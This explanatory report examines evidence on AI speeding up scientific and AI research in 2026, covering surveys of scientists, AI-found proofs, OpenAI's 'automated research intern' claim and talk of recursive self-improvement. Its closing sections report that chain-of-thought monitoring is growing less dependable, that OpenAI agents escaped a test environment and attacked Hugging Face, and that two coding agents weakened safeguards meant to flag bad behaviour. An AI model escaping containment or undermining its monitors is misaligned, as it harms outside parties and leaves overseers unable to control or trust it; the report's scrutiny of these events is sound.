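In November, OpenAI published its own evidence on the pace of research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists in a programme that gives academics free access to OpenAI's best models, using software to sort 580,186 messages, sent between 20 August and 22 September, by type of task. Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages and writing another 26.9%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*. Only 0.4% were requests for the model to carry out a whole research project by itself. The figures suggest that most scientists in the programme used AI as an assistant, although they don't measure the share of work it did, since one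 request for a whole project could replace days of effort. According to OpenAI's summary of *Science at the Frontier*, 68% used AI to develop research ideas.

The figures on speed come from a much smaller group, the 251 scientists who also answered a survey. On average, they estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reported that the estimated gain was largest in coding, which they thought would take nearly three times as long. About 45% said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the model's value.

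The survey also asked them to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Almost all (97.6%) expected AI to bring it forward, 72% by at least three years, but only 21.6% by seven years or more. Weil described fitting 25 years of science into five. At that pace, a ten-year discovery would take two years, arriving eight years early. More than three-quarters of these scientists, who had applied for extra access to AI, therefore expected a smaller gain than he did.

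The estimates warrant caution. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, and the respondents chose to take a survey about AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature, as relayed by 许, that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Nobody timed the scientists or compared them with colleagues who worked without AI. The study is useful for showing what scientists ask AI to do, but it does not show that they make discoveries sooner.

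Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a study that was independent of OpenAI, though not of the AI industry. Their paper, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), combined a survey of 637 scientists with 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, and put most of that time back into research. The saving is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, far less than the near-halving of time that OpenAI's respondents reported for selected tasks.

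The same survey supports the objection Andy Cooper and others had made about laboratory work. According to Hall, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% also spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

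The work that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose half of a project's time goes to desk work and half to experiments. If AI makes the desk work 1.9 times as fast and does nothing for the experiments, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.9), or about 1.3, times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. For a fivefold gain, the work that AI cannot speed up must take no more than a fifth of the original time, which may be possible in mathematics but usually isn't in biology.

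Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) looked at 207,000 research sessions with Claude. The main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), was that scientists mostly give AI the tasks it is already good at, rather than their hardest problems. This fits Weil's account of how adoption starts, but it also means that scientists can use AI heavily with almost no effect on the slowest part of a project.

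Publication records do not depend on self-reported savings. A study in Nature found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but on a narrower range of topics, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). Discussing OpenAI's survey, Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, similarly warned that scientists who get their ideas from AI may gather around the same popular subjects. Some of the large gap in output may exist because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner, and more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

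### Proofs that nobody has digested

By December 2026, research had sped up most clearly in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. But they also want to know why a theorem is true, and the new proofs arrived faster than people could study them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler result on 15 August, and a check in Lean confirmed the proof a week later. They still had to work out how to explain it, and they worked around the clock to make it readable. When they released it in September, Buckmaster apologised that the write-up could "only be described as AI slop".

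On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, credit and the passing on of understanding between researchers (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*). A day earlier, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) welcomed the proof as "a milestone in the history of mathematics" but raised questions about authorship and open access to the tools. The concern about understanding is partly about training. Someone interviewed for The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* compared working on a hard problem to lifting weights at a gym, where having a machine lift them for you defeats the purpose.

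The comparison applies better to students than to users of a theorem. An engineer who needs a result can rely on a checked proof without having worked it out. The loss is more serious for researchers, because the methods in a proof often matter more than its conclusion. The Navier–Stokes proof built on ideas that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked out and published for others to use.

OpenAI responded by treating its models' manuscripts as "raw research data" and asking outside experts to organise the study of them. This is a reasonable way to handle a 160-page argument that no person wrote, and with it OpenAI acknowledged that a correct proof is not yet a finished piece of mathematics. It also leaves the slow work of reading and explaining the proofs to mathematicians, whose numbers cannot grow quickly enough to keep up as more arrive.

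## The automated research intern and the automated AI researcher

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, eight weeks after Weil announced OpenAI for Science, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two targets for automated research. Altman repeated them on X the next day, in a post that Kellogg (2025) copied into *Bluesky Thread*. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he called the 2026 target "plausible" on the livestream.

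Weil's forecasts were about scientists in many fields working faster with AI. The October targets were about an AI system that does research itself, and OpenAI came to apply them mainly to one field, AI development. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it. The company gave this a lower priority than automated AI research, which it considered more urgent.

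### What counts as an intern

In October 2025 Pachocki said the intern would significantly speed up human scientific research, The Decoder reported. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* quotes Pachocki describing the 2028 researcher as a system "capable of autonomously delivering on" larger research projects. He also said it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", which "AI researcher" can also mean, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the target to be a system that could do original science from start to finish.

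Pachocki gave *MIT Technology Review* an interview in March 2026. According to a summary of Arnett (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the magazine wrote that OpenAI planned "an autonomous AI research intern" by September and, for 2028, a system of many agents that could tackle problems too large for people. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told *The Information* that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

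OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It described the 2028 system as one that would advance deep learning (the method behind current AI models) and alignment (the work of making AI act as people intend).

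This definition is narrower than the earlier descriptions. It replaces "autonomous" with "under human direction", covers AI research rather than science as a whole, and no longer requires the intern to speed anything up. The earlier wording was too loose to prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, and human interns also work under supervision. But OpenAI gave this definition in the same post in which it declared success.

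### The September measurements

OpenAI's evidence came from its own research staff. The company counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The top 10% used more than $7,000 worth.

The most widely quoted figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculated that the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who kept four agents busy for a little over six hours would reach that total. Until June, the agents had logged fewer workdays in total than the human staff.

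Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure measures how long agents work, not what they produce. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. Agents also do work that nobody would have found time for, such as an extra check on a training run, which adds to the total without replacing anyone. The figure shows how much work people delegated, and Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, similarly objected that it does not show that research became three times as fast.

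OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. It acknowledged that its computing power had grown too, which by itself would allow more experiments. A drop in requests for technical help is less dramatic but more persuasive, and it suggests that agents had taken over a job colleagues used to do for each other. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked them up. One team stopped holding its help sessions.

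OpenAI sorted the work that researchers delegated to the agents into six phases of AI research, using a classification from Epoch AI, a research institute. The phases run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, which understates the role of planning because a one-page plan can direct a week of programming. Even so, OpenAI wrote that people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

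OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

The company left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which can change the success rate considerably. If agents succeed at 40 out of 100 tasks, fail at 30, and the outcome of the other 30 is unclear, this method gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

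### The November update

On 18 November OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This time it estimated how often agents finished a task with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
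| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the rates would rise even with the same models. The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

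Use of the agents grew faster than their success. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, about four times the August figure, though part of the increase came from a switch to more expensive models. Running time reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that the researchers found the agents useful.

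Some of them also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used the November figures to argue that influential forecasts of AI progress were far too high. Many of these forecasts build on the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's tests gave 26.7 hours for the start of September, 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data, which works out at about 12 minutes.

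The comparison is harsh on agents because tests of this kind have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, while a researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible request. But real research includes such requests, so Naam's figures are a good reason not to infer from test results that agents can work reliably on their own for days.

### Whether OpenAI met the goal

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI's defence is that it described its methods and admitted their limits. It called its measurements preliminary and wrote that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. Even Naam praised it for publishing more than its rivals.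 This disclosure makes the claim easier to examine, but outsiders still cannot see the tasks or repeat the grading.

The evidence for the claim is also incomplete, because OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days but its headline success rates stop at eight hours. If a three-day task consisted of three eight-hour parts, and an agent had an independent 35% chance of completing each one unaided, it would finish the whole task only about 4% of the time. The real rate could be higher, since an agent that completes one part of a project is probably well suited to the rest. The qualifier "under human direction" is also important, because a supervisor who corrects each failed part before the next one starts could raise the rate much further.

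OpenAI probably met the goal as it had defined it. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows any amount of steering, so a system that sometimes completes a three-day task with help would qualify. The Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI's agents had finished the day before the announcement, also shows that its models could sustain much longer work, at least in mathematics and at great expense. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a researcher could hand over a three-day project and rely on the result.

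Anthropic allowed a more independent test by METR, which found that in October 2026 the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Rundown AI reported. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The test addresses whether the models themselves are improving faster, which agent-workdays do not show. It was not a controlled experiment, though, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version.

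### What the 2028 target requires

The automated AI researcher would have to take on larger projects with far less help. Kahn expects it to set its own research questions, which OpenAI's researchers rarely delegated in 2026. There were early signs of change. In interviews for the November post, staff said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

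More ideas also require more checking. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Errors in AI research can be harder to find, because no tool can verify that a new training method will work on a larger model the way Lean can verify a proof.

Such a system could lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models design and build more capable successors with little human help, and those successors do the same. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasised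 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the process from speeding up further.

On that view, March 2028 is a cautious date, while Naam's figures make it look ambitious. Much depends on whether models acquire good research judgement as quickly as they have learned to program. One reason for doubt, which Pachocki gave in his essay, is that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Research judgement is hard to measure because nobody has a quick test for whether a question is worth two years of work.

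### Pachocki's warning

Pachocki had a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wrote that he feared no one was prepared for the consequences, and he called for "extreme caution". In its post the same day, OpenAI admitted that it did not know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the post never spelled out the abbreviation (Willison, 2026, *Research acceleration*).

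Pachocki's main technical concern was monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. The company tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that a model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote that the method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

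By then, these problems had arisen in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, as EconoTimes reported.

Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. Yet he also thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn called this circular. Pachocki proposed combining a slower pace with more automated safety research, but did not specify how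 slow the pace should be or who should set it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial slowdown may achieve little. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for models of that class fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop and left the total almost unchanged.
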